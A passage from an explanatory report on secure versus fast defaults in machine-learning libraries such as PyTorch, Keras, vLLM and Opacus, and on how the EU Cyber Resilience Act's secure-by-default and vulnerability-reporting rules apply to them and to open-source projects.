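The survey was small, and the team recruited participants through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Some of the extra comfort is justified, because both settings block simple attacks. But participants were more worried by `safe_mode=False` than by `weights_only=False`, even though either can let a malicious file run code. The researchers think the names contributed to the difference. A name such as `weights_only` or `allow_pickle` describes what the software will do, whereas "safe" implies a guarantee that the developers may be unable to keep.

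False confidence is a good reason to choose names and write documentation carefully, but a weak reason to keep an insecure default. If a safer loader stops nine out of ten malicious files, a user would have to try to load more than ten times as many malicious files as before to end up worse off. The survey measured how people felt about the settings, not how many files they would load, so it can't show whether anyone takes that much extra risk.

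Slow upgrades may be a bigger limitation. Digregorio and colleagues found that even after Keras 3.9.0 was released with important security fixes, 2.x versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, but they suggest that a new default can take years to reach everyone.

### Which fast defaults are worth changing

Replacing a fast default is easiest when programs still give the same results. vLLM's move to SHA-256 made the engine slightly slower without changing how the model worked, whereas some programs could no longer load their files after NumPy and PyTorch changed their defaults. Turning on anti-aliasing falls between these cases, because programs keep running but their models receive slightly different images.

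When the safer setting gives the same results and is only slightly slower, libraries have little reason to make the fast setting the default. The few users who need the last fraction of a percent of speed can turn on the faster option themselves.

The choice is harder for protections that slow the software a lot. A serving engine could refuse to share cached work until the operator states whether the users trust each other. The decision would then be made by someone who knows the answer, but every researcher with a laptop would have an extra step to complete. Judging by TorchServe's quick-start examples, this safeguard would probably be weakened by tutorials that soon included whichever answer made the server start fastest.

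The secure option also has to work for most users before it becomes the default. Opacus's secure mode depends on an outdated package that many people can't easily install. If the maintainers turned the mode on by default, many training programs would probably fail at the first step, and their developers would turn it off. The maintainers would need to repair or replace the package first.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

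The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU, whether hardware or software, to supply them "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration only for a product made to that customer's specifications.

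Under the Act, a manufacturer's obligations depend on an assessment of the product's security risks, so fast settings aren't banned as such. A company could probably justify using TF32 in an ordinary image classifier, but would find it harder to defend a management interface open to the internet with no password. The same list of requirements includes protecting the confidentiality of data, for example through encryption, and limiting the ways outsiders can reach the product.

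Under the Act, an update that slows a product down solely to reduce a security risk doesn't normally count as a "substantial modification", the legal term for a change that may affect whether a product still meets the rules. A new feature that improves performance but increases the security risk can count as one.

The rules take effect in stages, which the law firm DLA Piper summarises as follows:

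- Since 11 June 2026, the rules for the organisations that assess products have applied.
- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.
- From 11 December 2027, most of the other obligations will apply, including secure default configuration.

Under the reporting rules, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

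In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 practical examples. The guidance covers open-source software, the meaning of "substantial modification" and how to assess risks, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. It isn't binding, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects it to influence how national authorities enforce the law.

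Most of these libraries are open source, and the Act treats them more leniently than commercial products. It applies only to software supplied as part of a commercial activity. A free component that other companies build into their products falls under the rules for manufacturers only if its original developer makes money from it. Donations from companies, or code written by their employees, don't by themselves make a project commercial. The Act places no obligations on people who contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for.

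Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source projects can be "stewards" if the software is intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and are not allowed to put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software. The PyTorch Foundation may be a steward. Red Hat sells a commercial edition of vLLM and would probably count as a manufacturer for that product, even though the free version contains much of the same code.

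A library's volunteers can therefore keep a fast default, but a company that sells a product containing the library can't use that default as an excuse. The company's duties cover the whole product, including free components. If it finds a vulnerability in one of them, it has to tell the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix.

Whether the Act covers an online service depends on how customers use it. If the company with 40 business customers sold a phone app that couldn't work without the company's own vLLM servers, the Act would probably cover the processing on those servers as part of the app. It probably wouldn't cover a chat service that customers reach only through a website, although other EU security rules apply to many cloud providers.

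Under the Act, manufacturers should exercise "due diligence" when they choose components, for example by looking for a CE mark, checking whether a component receives regular security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running additional tests. A free library will often have no CE mark, and regular updates don't show whether its defaults suit the product. The databases can also omit a documented danger, as the withdrawn PyTorch advisory showed, so a manufacturer will usually have to read the documentation and test the finished product as well.
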